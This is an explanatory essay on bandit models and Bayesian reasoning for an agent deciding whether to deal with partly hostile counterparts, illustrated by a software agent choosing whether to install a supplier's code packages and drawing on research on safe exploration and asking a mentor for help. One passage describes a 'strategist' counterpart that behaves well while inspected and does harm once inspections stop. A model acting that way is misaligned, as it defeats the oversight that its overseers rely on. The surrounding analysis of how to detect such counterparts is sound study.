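# Dealing with Partly Hostile Counterparts: When to Refuse and When to Interact and Learn

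## The choice between dealing and refusing

A partly hostile counterpart is a person, organisation or program that sometimes helps and sometimes harms the agent dealing with it. The agent can refuse all dealings, which keeps it safe but prevents it from learning about the counterpart. Or it can deal and learn which of the counterpart's actions benefit it, suffering some harm in the process. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces the study of this problem to 1933 and to medical trials, where doctors could get useful data on a treatment only from patients whom it might hurt.

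For example, an outside supplier might offer code packages to a software agent, a program that builds applications for its owner without much supervision. The agent could install these ready-made pieces of software instead of writing the code itself. A good package saves work and is worth +1. A harmful one, which might leak passwords or corrupt files, is worth −10. Refusing is worth 0, because the agent then writes its own code, as it would have done without the supplier.

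These payoffs already require a supplier to be very reliable. If a share r of the packages does harm, the average package is worth (1 − r) − 10r, or 1 − 11r, which is above zero only when r is below 1/11, about 9%. So the agent should avoid a supplier whose packages are fine nine times out of ten, unless it can tell the harmful ones from the others.

### Three forms of partial hostility

"Hostile" here describes a dealing's effect on the agent, whatever the counterpart's motive. The agent loses 10 whether a supplier plants malicious code on purpose or means no harm but makes its money from packages that collect users' data. Motive still matters because it affects what the supplier will do next, and partly hostile counterparts come in three forms that differ in this respect.

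A *fixed mixture* is a supplier whose mix of good and bad packages stays the same whatever the agent does. For example, forty programmers might write the packages, two of whom are careless. The agent has to learn which product lines to avoid, and a bad package from one line is little evidence about the others.

With an *unknown type*, the supplier as a whole is either benign or hostile, and the agent does not know which. The two types overlap in what they ship, because benign suppliers make mistakes and hostile ones send plenty of clean code. Every package is evidence about all the others because they come from the same source. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys methods built on this idea, called type-based reasoning. Each type is a complete description of how the counterpart behaves, and the agent works out how likely each type is from what it has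 seen.

A *strategist* chooses when to harm. It sends clean packages while the agent inspects them, then sends a harmful one once the inspections stop or the agent gains access to something worth stealing. Until then, its record is identical to a benign supplier's, so past good conduct is much weaker evidence here than in the other two cases.

The agent usually cannot tell at the start which form it faces, since all three can produce twenty clean packages in a row. If it mistakes a strategist for a fixed mixture, it will relax its guard and give the strategist the opening it is waiting for. An agent that makes the opposite mistake treats two careless programmers as conspirators and discards the work of thirty-eight decent ones.

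### What a refusal hides

The agent learns what a package does by installing it, provided that any harm shows up reasonably soon, which real malicious code may be designed to prevent. If it refuses the package, it normally learns nothing. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies this asymmetry in a very simple setting, where a customer at a fruit stall can learn whether an apple is good only by eating it. The paper also mentions hiring, where a company that interviews only some applicants has to learn from those interviews what to look for in an application.

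The agent can therefore make two mistakes: installing a harmful package, which loses it 10, and refusing a good one, which loses it 1. It sees only the first loss, because nothing records the second. An agent that refuses everything will have no recorded losses and no way to find out whether its caution was wise. The same asymmetry biases its beliefs over time. Denrell (2024) explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that further trials tend to correct too high an opinion of an option, while too low an opinion tends to persist.

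Suppose a definite rule from a given set separates good apples from bad. Devale and his co-authors prove that the worst-case number of mistakes a customer makes while learning then depends on the number of apples, n, in one of four ways. It stays bounded, grows no faster than the logarithm of n, grows roughly as the square root of n, or grows in proportion to n. The set of rules determines which of these applies.

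A small example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the supplier has 100 packages, ten in each of ten product lines, and at most one line is good. The agent makes ten mistakes if it tries one package from each line and all the lines are bad, and also ten if it refuses everything and one line is good. Cleverer policies make somewhat fewer mistakes, but the number is still of the same order of magnitude.

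That count weights the two mistakes equally, but in the package case one is much worse than the other. Ten bad trials lose 100, while the one good line, if it exists, is worth 10 in total. The agent should refuse every line, even though it then won't learn whether one of them is good.

An agent that refuses can also sometimes learn what dealing would have been like. Slivkins distinguishes problems by how much the chooser sees of the options it passed up. An investor who buys one stock can check that evening how all the others did, whereas a news site that shows one headline never learns how many readers would have clicked on another. The package agent is normally in the news site's position, but other customers may publish their experiences with the supplier, and it can learn from those without installing anything. *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019) studies situations like this, in which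 several players watch each other's results and also receive background news that none of them has to experiment to get. The difficulty is free-riding, since every customer would rather that someone else installed the package first.

### Refusal as the safe arm, dealing as the risky one

The standard mathematical treatment is the bandit model, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces a row of machines, called arms, whose average payoffs he does not know. Each round he pulls one arm and sees only what that arm pays. He has to divide his pulls between exploitation, choosing the arm that looks best so far, and exploration, choosing an arm partly to learn from the result.

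Two arms are enough to model the package agent's choice. Refusal is the safe arm, with a known payoff of 0. Dealing is the risky arm, and its average payoff depends on what the supplier is like, which the agent does not know. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) describes a version that economists use widely. Chance determines at the start whether the risky arm is good or bad, and this never changes. Each pull has a cost. A good arm sometimes yields a prize that more than covers the cost on average, and a bad arm never yields anything.

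The agent's *belief* is a single number that summarises everything the agent has learnt so far. It is the probability that the supplier is benign or, for a fixed mixture, that one particular kind of package is. In the model of Renault and his co-authors, a single player does best by pulling the risky arm while the belief is above a certain threshold and switching to the safe arm when it falls below. The switch is permanent because new evidence comes only from the risky arm, so the belief no longer changes once the player stops pulling it.

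The threshold is lower than the belief at which a single dealing would break even. The agent accepts some dealings that lose on average, because a good result makes many profitable ones possible later. How much those later dealings are worth depends on the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next period's payoff relative to this period's. At 0.9, a good package next period counts as 0.9 today and one in two periods as 0.81. An endless run of good packages, one each period, is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, which equals the loss from one harmful package. At 0.99 the same run is worth 100, so a more patient agent can justify risking larger losses to learn about a counterpart.

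The agent has a decision to make only if the safe payoff, here 0, lies between the risky arm's two possible average payoffs, an assumption that *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (2019) states explicitly. Regardless of its beliefs, the agent would refuse if a benign supplier's packages were worth less than 0 on average, and accept if a hostile supplier's packages were worth more than 0 on average.

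The usual score for comparing policies is *regret*, the payoff lost relative to always choosing the best option in hindsight. Slivkins computes it from average payoffs to remove the effect of luck. Regret is then the best arm's average payoff times the number of rounds, minus the sum of the average payoffs of the arms actually chosen. Suppose a benign supplier's packages do harm 2% of the time, which makes each worth 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78 on average, and a hostile supplier's do harm 50% of the time, which makes each worth 0.5 − 5 = −4.5. Over 100 offers, three simple policies compare as follows.

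| Policy | Regret if the supplier is benign | Regret if it is hostile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse every package | 78 | 0 |
| Install ten, then refuse the rest | 70.2 | 45 |
| Install every package | 0 | 450 |

The middle policy looks foolish because it doesn't depend on what the ten packages did. An agent that continued after good results and stopped after bad ones would do far better. Most bandit theory is about the size of that improvement.

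As Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, the usual formula for regret compares the agent's choices with other choices as if the counterpart's behaviour would have stayed the same, but a strategic counterpart would have reacted differently.

### What one package proves

The agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. Take the odds that the supplier is benign rather than hostile, and multiply them by the probability of the new result under "benign" divided by its probability under "hostile". Say that a benign supplier's package does harm 10% of the time and a hostile one's 50%. A harmful package then multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.5, which is to say it divides them by 5. A clean package multiplies them by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. An agent that starts at even odds gets these values:

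| Packages installed | Odds, benign to hostile | Belief that the supplier is benign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One clean | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| Five clean | 18.9 to 1 | 95% |
| One harmful | 0.2 to 1 | 17% |
| One harmful, three clean | 1.17 to 1 | 54% |

A harmful package changes the agent's belief about a supplier more than a clean one does, because benign suppliers rarely send harmful code, while both benign and hostile suppliers often send clean code. After a harmful package, three clean ones are enough to restore the supplier's reputation, but the agent needs ten to recover its financial losses. An agent that considered only its belief about the supplier could therefore justify dealings that do it considerable damage.

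No result in the table settles the question, either. Packages rarely provide the kind of proof found in the model of Renault and his co-authors, where one success proves that the arm is good and the belief jumps to 1.

The update also depends on having the right types on the list. Albrecht and Stone warn that beliefs over a wrong set of types can lead to wrong predictions, and that the beliefs themselves will not reveal the error. In the package case, a supplier might be neither of the two types and do harm 25% of the time. After 100 packages, 25 of them harmful, the agent has lost 250 and gained 75, a net loss of 175. Yet its odds have risen to about 47 to 1 in favour of "benign", a probability of 98%, because a 25% rate fits the 10% type slightly better than the 50% type. The agent would have caught the problem early if it had also tracked its running total of payoffs.

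The 10% figure is convenient for showing how updating works, but it lies just above the break-even rate of 1/11, so even a package from a supplier known to be benign is worth 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1. An agent that could only refuse a supplier or install whatever it sent would refuse both types, however favorable the evidence. Renault and his co-authors rule out the equivalent case in their model as trivial. It stops being trivial if the benign supplier's rate is lower, like the 2% used above, or if the agent can do something other than take packages as they come. For instance, a check that caught half of the harmful packages would raise the average value from −0.1 to +0.4, before subtracting the resources spent on checking.

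### What the agent has to settle

An agent in this position faces a series of questions, and their order matters, because an early answer can make the later ones pointless.

1. Is a first dealing worth its risk, given the belief, the payoffs and the dealings that might follow?
2. If it goes badly, can the agent undo the harm?
3. Which of the supplier's packages should it try?
4. Does the supplier behave differently when the agent tests it?
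5. What should the agent check before installing, and how much is a check worth?
6. How far should it follow the supplier's advice when it has no way of checking it?
7. How long should a refusal last, and what would justify another try?
8. Given all that, should it refuse, explore or verify?

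## Calculating whether a first dealing is worth its risk

Whether the agent should install a new supplier's first package depends on four numbers: the agent's belief p that the supplier is benign, the discount factor d, the gain g from a good package and the loss L from a harmful one. In the running example, g is 1 and L is 10. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume for now that benign suppliers never send harmful packages and hostile suppliers send only harmful ones.

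If there will only ever be one dealing, installing the package is worth pg − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero when

p > L/(g + L).

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 10, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91, which matches the break-even harm rate of 1/11 found earlier. The agent only has to know whether p is above or below the threshold.

### The value of being able to stop

Now let the supplier offer one package every period, indefinitely. A benign supplier is worth g + dg + d²g + …, which adds up to g/(1 − d). A hostile one costs the agent L once, because the agent sees the harm and refuses everything afterwards. Dealing is better than refusing when pg/(1 − d) is larger than (1 − p)L, or

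p > L(1 − d)/(g + L(1 − d)).

The threshold is 0.50 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.09 at 0.99, so the more patient agent should try even a supplier that is probably hostile.

The threshold depends heavily on d, so the agent needs a way to choose d. In *Lecture 5*, notes from a Stanford course, Goodman (2009) gives a rule of thumb that an agent planning for T periods should use a discount factor of about 1 − 1/T. The rule is exact in this example. Ten equally weighted dealings give a threshold of 0.50, the same as d = 0.9, and a hundred give 0.09, the same as d = 0.99. The agent can therefore choose d by estimating how many packages it is likely to want from this supplier, which is easier than judging how much it values the future.

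Repetition lowers the threshold only because the agent can stop installing packages. If it had to decide today whether to install every package forever, it would again need a belief of 0.91, because repetition would multiply the possible gain and the possible loss by the same factor.

With a belief of 0.7 and a discount factor of 0.9, the first package on its own is worth 0.7 − 3 = −2.3. But it has a 0.7 chance of leading to a series of good packages worth 9 today, which adds 6.3 and brings the total to +4.0. If the agent could not act on what it learned from the first package, its best choice would be to refuse, for a payoff of 0. The difference of 4.0 is the *value of information*, which is what the agent gains by choosing after it has seen a result instead of once and for all beforehand.

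In this example, the value of information is zero for beliefs below 0.50, since the agent refuses either way. It peaks at 8.2 when the belief is 0.91, where the agent is indifferent between accepting and refusing a single dealing. Above 0.91 it falls, reaching zero when the agent is certain of its supplier and so gains nothing from the freedom to stop.

### When harm shows only some of the time

Few hostile suppliers would reveal their hostility with the first package. Suppose that a hostile supplier does harm in 20% of dealings and otherwise sends good code worth +1. Its average package is worth 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. One harmful package still proves that the supplier is hostile, because benign suppliers never send one, but the agent has to install five packages on average to get that proof.

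H is the expected loss from starting to deal with such a supplier. The first package loses 1.2 on average. With probability 0.8 it is clean, and the agent then faces the same expected loss H one period later, discounted by 0.9. So H = 1.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 × H, which gives H = 1.2/0.28, or about 4.3. A benign supplier is worth 10 at this discount factor, so the threshold is 4.3/(10 + 4.3) = 0.30.

A supplier that causes the agent a loss of exactly 1.2 with every package does the same damage per dealing, but the agent finds out at once that it is hostile, and the threshold is only about 0.11. The next table compares hostile suppliers that all cause an average loss of 1.2 per package but differ in how often the harm occurs.

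| What the hostile supplier does | Average number of packages until harm shows | Expected cost before the agent stops | Threshold at d = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loses the agent 1.2 every time | 1 | 1.2 | 0.11 |
| Loses it 10 in 20% of dealings | 5 | 4.3 | 0.30 |
| Loses it 109 in 2% of dealings | 50 | 10.2 | 0.50 |
| Does harm that never shows | No limit | 12 | 0.55 |

The last figure equals the threshold for a single dealing, 1.2/2.2, because having many dealings doesn't help an agent that learns nothing from them.

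When a counterpart reveals itself slowly, the early dealings also look bad if judged individually. Each clean package from the 20% supplier multiplies the odds of "benign" by 1/0.8, or 1.25. An agent that starts at 0.30 needs five clean packages to reach 0.57, the first belief in the sequence at which the next package is worth installing for its own sake. An owner who reviewed the decisions one at a time would correctly object that none of the five installations was worth its risk by itself.

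Assuming that benign suppliers never do harm simplifies the calculation but understates their risk. With the harm rates used earlier to compare regret, 2% for a benign supplier and 50% for a hostile one, the threshold for a single dealing is 0.85. For repeated dealings at d = 0.9, it is 0.55 if the agent stops for good at the first harmful package. A more forgiving agent would do slightly better, because after five clean packages and one harmful one, its belief that the supplier is benign is still higher than it was at the start.

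### The Gittins index

These calculations require the agent to specify in advance what benign and hostile suppliers look like. The agent may have no idea, and it may also have several suppliers to choose from. The *Gittins index* deals with both problems by giving each option a single number that depends only on that option and the discount factor. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains this number as the certain payoff that would leave the agent indifferent between taking that payoff and trying the uncertain option.

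They illustrate this with closed boxes. The agent already has a prize of 10, may open boxes at a cost of 1 each, and can keep only one prize. Box A contains 14 with probability 1/2, and Box B contains 18 with probability 1/5. Each is otherwise empty. Opening only A gains the agent 1 on average, and opening only B gains 0.6, so an agent that looks one step ahead opens A.

A's index is the prize x that, if already in hand, would make the agent indifferent to opening A. It solves (14 − x)/2 = 1, so x is 12. For B the equation is (18 − x)/5 = 1, and x is 13. B has the higher index, so the agent should open it first. The expected result is then 11.4, against 11.3 for opening A first. If B is empty the agent can still open A, so it loses little by trying for the less likely prize first.

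For options that yield repeated payoffs, such as suppliers, the index is a payoff per period. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) gives the formula. For any rule about when to stop using the option, the formula divides the expected discounted payoff up to the stopping point by the expected discounted number of periods up to that point. The index is the highest ratio that any stopping rule can achieve. Refusal has an index of 0, so the agent should deal when a supplier's index is above 0. The thresholds above are the beliefs at which the index is 0.

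In 1974, Gittins and Jones published a theorem that always choosing the option with the highest index maximises the expected discounted payoff, provided the options are independent and each changes only when the agent chooses it. A supplier that comes under new management while the agent is refusing to deal with it violates the second condition.

Villar and her co-authors tabulate the index for a treatment whose success is worth 1 and whose failure is worth 0. They use a discount factor of 0.99 and a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before any results. The same table applies to packages once the payoffs are rescaled. With payoffs of +1 and −10, the break-even success rate is 10/11, or about 0.909, so the agent should deal when the tabulated index is above that.

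| Supplier's record | Expected share of clean packages | Index | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 0.870 | Refuse |
| One clean | 0.67 | 0.910 | Deal, barely |
| One harmful | 0.33 | 0.701 | Refuse |
| Five clean, one harmful | 0.75 | 0.886 | Refuse |

The agent should refuse a supplier with no record, even with about a hundred dealings ahead, because the uniform prior is pessimistic. It gives the supplier only a 1 in 11 chance of being worth dealing with, and a package from a supplier who is worth dealing with has an average value of only 0.5. The refusal is therefore consistent with the threshold of 0.09 found above for the same discount factor. Where most suppliers are decent, the agent should start from a more favourable prior, which will give a higher index.

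In the second row, the customer has seen one clean package, perhaps one that another customer installed. The next package is still worth −2.7 on average, but surprisingly, dealing is the better choice according to the index. The margin is about 0.001, so a slightly different prior would reverse this result. Still, the example shows how large an expected loss a patient agent can justify when a good result would lead to many more dealings.

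When the agent is very patient, using the index amounts to judging an untried supplier by the best it could plausibly turn out to be. In *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, Russo (2019) proves that, for options whose payoffs follow a bell curve, the index approaches a high percentile of the agent's belief about the option's average payoff as the discount factor approaches 1. At a discount factor of 0.99, it would be roughly the 99th percentile.

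### Learning from good news and from bad news

A quiet period is reassuring with packages, where any news is bad, but worrying with counterparts whose news is good. Suppose the agent can subscribe, for 1.2 per period, to a service that searches its software for security flaws. A good service finds a flaw about once every five periods, and each find is worth 11, so the agent gains 2.2 − 1.2 = 1 per period on average. A bad service finds nothing, so the agent loses 1.2 per period. These averages are the same as for the supplier that harms in 20% of dealings, but here each period without a find is evidence that the service is bad.

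Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, analyse this case. Their model is the one with a safe arm and a risky arm described earlier, set in continuous time, so that a good arm's prizes arrive at random moments. The name comes from the waiting time for a prize, which follows an exponential distribution. If g is what a good arm gains per period relative to refusal, and L is what a bad arm loses, their cutoff for a lone agent becomes

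p* = μL/((μ + 1)g + μL), with μ = r/λ.

Here r is the discount rate and λ is the rate at which a good arm delivers prizes. A discount factor of 0.9 gives r = 1/9, and one prize every five periods gives λ = 0.2, so μ is about 0.56 and the cutoff is 0.30. As prizes become rarer, μ grows without limit and the cutoff rises toward L/(g + L), the threshold for a single dealing. More frequent prizes or greater patience lowers the cutoff.

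*Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) studies the bad-news case, in which the risky arm causes losses at random moments. Its example is Airbus, which went back to nickel–cadmium batteries for its A350 after lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires in several incidents on Boeing's 787. When a good machine never fails, the paper's cutoff for a lone agent reduces to the formula above, with λ now standing for the rate at which a bad machine fails. For the supplier that harms in 20% of dealings, the formula gives 0.30, as the direct calculation did. When good machines also fail occasionally, there is no such formula, and the cutoff has to be calculated numerically.

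The agent thus starts dealing at the same belief in both cases, but what happens next is very different. Suppose it starts at 0.50. Its belief falls while the flaw-finding service finds nothing, and when it reaches 0.30, after 4.2 periods, the agent permanently cancels the subscription. A good service has a 43% chance of finding nothing by then, so even under the best possible policy, the agent drops almost half of the good services it tries.

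The agent becomes more confident that the package supplier is benign with each clean package, and it keeps accepting packages until the first harmful one. It never drops a benign supplier, but it stays with a hostile one for five packages on average.

In the good-news case, this makes a permanent refusal weaker evidence that a service is bad. A service that an agent stopped using because nothing came of it may well be good. Villar and her colleagues similarly note that policies that maximise discounted payoffs do not keep trying every option from time to time, forever, as an agent must to be sure of eventually finding the best one.

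### Why several customers explore too little

The agent may be one of several customers facing the same choice. Suppose there are ten, and they see each other's results and act as a group to maximize their average payoff. Each trial then informs all ten, so μ + 10 replaces μ + 1 in the formula above. The cutoff falls from 0.30 to 0.06, so the group would try some counterparts that a customer acting alone should refuse.

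Customers who each act in their own interest do much worse, because they free-ride on each other's trials. Keller and colleagues show that if all the customers follow the same strategy, based only on their shared belief, they stop testing when that belief reaches 0.30, just as a lone customer would. The total amount of testing is therefore the same however many customers there are.

Starting from a belief of 0.50, ten self-interested customers therefore buy a total of 4.2 periods of service before they all give up, whereas a cooperating group would buy 13.8. The self-interested customers have a 43% chance of abandoning a good service, compared with 6% for the group. They also test slowly, because when their beliefs are in the middle range, each commits only part of its resources and waits to see what the others find.

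Taking turns helps somewhat. Keller and his co-authors construct equilibria in which one customer tests while the others watch, and then they swap. If they swap only finitely many times, the last tester stops at 0.30 because nobody will test afterwards, but the customers still do the same amount of testing faster. They can come close to the group's cutoff only by alternating infinitely often, in smaller and smaller turns, and even then they learn more slowly than they should.

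The problem is less severe when customers learn from breakdowns. Keller and Rady find that self-interested customers will then start dealing at beliefs too pessimistic for a lone customer to start. With ten customers and the 20% supplier, the starting point under their equations is about 0.23.

| | One customer | Ten acting as a group | Ten acting separately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning from good news | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
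| Learning from bad news | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

The reason is that a period without breakdowns persuades the other customers to join in, and the customer that went first then benefits from their results. In the good-news case, the first customer can attract the others only by winning a prize, and by then it already knows that the counterpart is good and has nothing left to learn from them. Keller and Rady also find that when two customers learn from breakdowns and are pessimistic about the counterpart, the one who waits can end up worse off than the one who tests.

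An agent that plans to wait for other customers' reports should therefore check whether anyone is producing them. If the customers can agree to share the losses from testing, they remove most of the reason to wait, and the agent can accept a risk it would have been right to refuse if it bore the losses alone.

### Conditions for the advice to explore

Every result so far that recommends dealing below the one-dealing threshold assumes that the agent can survive a bad outcome, notice it, and learn something from it about the next outcome.

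The possible loss must have a moderate limit. Scully and Terenin's version of the index theorem assumes payoffs of limited size for an agent that discounts an endless future. If the agent can lose 1,000 instead of 10 on the worst package, the threshold for repeated dealings at d = 0.9 rises from 0.50 to 0.99. A loss that ends the agent's ability to deal at all is worse still, because no later gains can make up for it.

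The supplier's record is a poor guide to whether this condition holds. If 1% of packages cause a disaster, a hundred packages still have a 37% chance of including none. The agent has to look instead at what a package could do with the access it gets. If the threshold keeps rising as the agent adds rarer and worse outcomes to the list, the agent cannot rely on L.

The agent must also be able to see the results. Suppose it notices only half of the harmful packages from the 20% supplier, while its owner is harmed by all of them. The threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.39. Worse, the agent will count each harmful package it misses as clean and grow more confident as a result. One sign of this problem is that the owner might suffer losses that can't be traced to any entry in the agent's log. Another is that a different customer might report harm from a package the agent recorded as clean. Harm discovered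 months after installation is also a sign, since the agent may have installed many more packages in the meantime because it relied on a wrong record.

The calculation assumes that the counterpart's behaviour does not depend on the agent's policy, which is the condition most likely to fail when the counterpart is hostile. It treats a 20% harm rate as fixed, but a strategic supplier has no fixed rate, and a trial measures only how it behaves during trials. A harm rate that changes when the agent does something different, such as granting wider access or placing larger orders, is a sign of this problem. For example, twenty clean packages followed by three harmful ones hardly fit any constant rate. At 20%, the clean run alone has about a 1% chance, and at a rate low enough to make the clean run likely, three harmful packages in a row would be even less likely than that.

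When a counterpart can react, exploration can be worthless even if the counterpart is almost certainly good. Deb, Mitchell and Pai (2022), in *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting*, study a bandit model in which a self-interested expert controls the risky arm and wants the client to keep using it. A good expert sometimes has sound ideas and sometimes doubtful ones, while a bad expert has only worthless ones. A single success proves that the expert is good, so a good expert who has not yet had one is tempted to try doubtful ideas too, since the client bears the loss if they fail.

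Suppose that failures are so harmful that the client would lose on average if a good expert tried every doubtful idea. Deb and his co-authors prove that the client then never hires the expert, however slight its doubt that the expert is good, provided that an expert who proves good can expect some further business. The relationship can work perfectly if the client is certain, but any doubt reduces its value to zero and rules out even a first dealing, because of the good expert's efforts to prove itself.

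## Harm that cannot be undone

In the last section, the agent could justify risky first dealings because it could stop after a bad result and keep earning. Now suppose a harmful package ruins the agent by leaking a client's passwords. The owner shuts the agent down, and it loses all its future income. Let y be the agent's income per period when it refuses the supplier and writes its own code. The earlier calculations set y to 0 because the agent kept this income whatever the supplier did, but we now have to include y because ruin would end it.

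With a benign supplier the agent earns g + y every period, which is worth (g + y)/(1 − d) today. If it refuses, it earns y every period, worth y/(1 − d). If the supplier is hostile and its first package ruins the agent, the agent earns nothing from that period on. Dealing is therefore better than refusing when p(g + y)/(1 − d) is larger than y/(1 − d), or

p > y/(g + y).

When the harm is permanent, the discount factor doesn't affect the threshold, because patience raises the value of the good packages to come and the value of the income the agent could lose by the same factor. With an income of 10 and a gain of 1, the threshold is 0.91 at every discount factor. When the agent could recover from a loss of 10, the threshold at a discount factor of 0.99 was only 0.09. Being able to stop doesn't help the agent here, because it finds out that the supplier is hostile only when it can no longer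 use the knowledge.

Patience can even make the agent more cautious. The thresholds below, for example, are for dealing with the hostile supplier that does harm in 20% of dealings and otherwise sends good code.

| Discount factor | Harm costs 10 and the agent carries on | Harm ruins the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.91 |

An agent that ignores the future treats the two kinds of harm alike, since ruin costs it one period's income of 10. The gap between the two thresholds grows as the agent cares more about the future.

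### Small risks that add up

An agent that installs 1,000 packages, each with a 0.1% chance of ruin, has only a 37% chance (0.999 to the power 1,000) of avoiding ruin. Each package looks worthwhile on its own, with a gain of almost 1 against an expected loss of 0.01 in current income, so it is harder to turn down than one with a 20% chance of ruin.

If each dealing carries a known chance q of ruin, the agent should deal only when

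q < g(1 − d)/(y + g(1 − d)).

With the same income and gain, the agent can accept a risk of about 1% per dealing at a discount factor of 0.9, 0.1% at 0.99 and 0.01% at 0.999. By Goodman's rule of thumb, these factors correspond to plans for ten, a hundred and a thousand dealings. The agent can therefore accept a total risk of roughly g/y, or 10%, over its whole plan, however many dealings the plan includes. A thousand dealings at 0.1% each carry far more risk than this. At a discount factor of 0.999, accepting them is worth about 5,500 to the agent, including its other income, while refusing them all is worth 10,000.

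A series of ordinary losses can also ruin an agent that depends on a reserve. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, 2022) studies a bandit model in which play ends once the total payoff falls below a set level. The regret then has two parts, the usual regret if the player survives and the probability of ruin. Riou proves a lower bound on the probability of ruin and finds policies that match it. No single policy is best for every set of options, so Riou looks for a policy that can't be improved for one set without getting worse for another.

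Even a good supplier carries some of this risk. Suppose the agent has a reserve of 10 and no other income, and 2% of the supplier's packages do harm. Each package is worth 0.78 on average, but an agent that installs them all has a 4.5% chance of running out of money at some point. A reserve of 20 would reduce that chance to about 0.3%.

### Exploring until something goes wrong

Much of the theory of learning by trial and error assumes that the learner can always get back to where it was. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop this assumption and examine what happens to an agent that explores thoroughly. They call an agent "asymptotically optimal" if, in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, its expected future payoff approaches the best it could achieve from its situation at the time.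 This standard is lenient, because even an agent stuck in a trap meets it if nothing it could do there would be any better.

They prove that, for any given event, such an agent will with probability 1 eventually either cause it or permanently lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that no course of action open to it could destroy it any more.

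In the proof, the agent has tried a certain kind of package n times, with poor results, and wants to give up on it. But it can't rule out a world in which everything so far would have looked the same and one more try would bring the highest possible payoff forever. The agent has to do well in that world too, so it can't stop after n tries, however large n is. It therefore tries everything infinitely often. If one of those things has even a 1% chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving k tries is 0.99 to the power k, which goes to zero as k grows.

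The theorem assumes that the agent's real environment doesn't offer near-maximal rewards forever, since an agent that found such rewards could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that the result holds without this assumption for the asymptotically optimal agents known so far. They also prove a slightly weaker result for agents that only have to do well on average over time.

An agent that assigns probabilities to the possible worlds and maximises its expected payoff can avoid this by giving up exploration. In an example from Cohen and his co-authors, a familiar action always gives a payoff of 1/2. Another action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.59 per period on average, against 0.50 for never trying it. After a failed try at step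 100, the chance that the second action will ever give 1 is only 1 in 103, and another try is worth at most 0.46. The agent then stops trying it for good, and so might miss the higher payoff. Cohen and his co-authors consider this reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring.

### Asking instead of trying

If the agent can learn only by trying things, it has no safe way to find out whether an unfamiliar package is the best or the worst it will ever see. Asking someone who knows avoids this problem. Cohen and his co-authors design an agent called Mentee that leaves all its exploration to a mentor. Mentee hands control to the mentor with a probability that rises with how much it expects to learn, and otherwise does what looks best given its current beliefs. They prove that the probability of handing over control falls to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as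 well as the mentor.

They also tested Mentee on a simulated 10 × 10 grid where about a fifth of the squares held traps that imposed a penalty of 30 per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

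The guarantee makes only Mentee's exploration safe. Mentee can still run into disaster while doing what it wrongly believes to be best, and the guarantee is no help if the mentor is reckless.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) also deals with the agent's own mistakes. In its model, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. The agent never sees these probabilities. It learns only from a mentor, who shows it what to do in the current situation when it asks. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of surviving all T rounds minus its own. The aim is for both this regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows.

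The agent needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. The paper assumes *local generalisation*, meaning that following the mentor's answer from a similar situation adds a risk at most proportional to how different the two situations are.

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that the task is impossible in general. In the worst case, any agent whose share of questions falls to zero as T grows becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. A simplified version of their construction shows why. Suppose there are 10,000 product lines, each with one safe and one unsafe way of installing its packages, and an agent can't infer the answer for one line from the others. Each unsafe installation has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing ruin. An agent that installs a million packages, spread evenly over the lines, and asks 1,000 questions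 has to guess for at least 90% of the lines, so it makes about 450,000 unsafe installations. Its chance of avoiding ruin is about 1 in 77,000.

Here the agent could ask about every line while asking about only 1% of its packages. The proof rules this out by letting the number of lines grow with T, faster than the number of questions.

The problem can be solved if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern. The agent must know a class of possible policies that includes the mentor's, and the class must be simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are never fatal. (Formally, the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the situations are also sufficiently spread out. Both dimensions measure a class's complexity.) Under these conditions, Plaut and his co-authors give an algorithm whose regret and share of questions both approach zero.

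The algorithm asks the mentor for help at random times to find out which candidate policies agree with the mentor, and it gives less weight to those that don't. This keeps its mistakes rare. It also asks whenever the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take. This limits the danger of each mistake, because the algorithm acts alone only in familiar situations.

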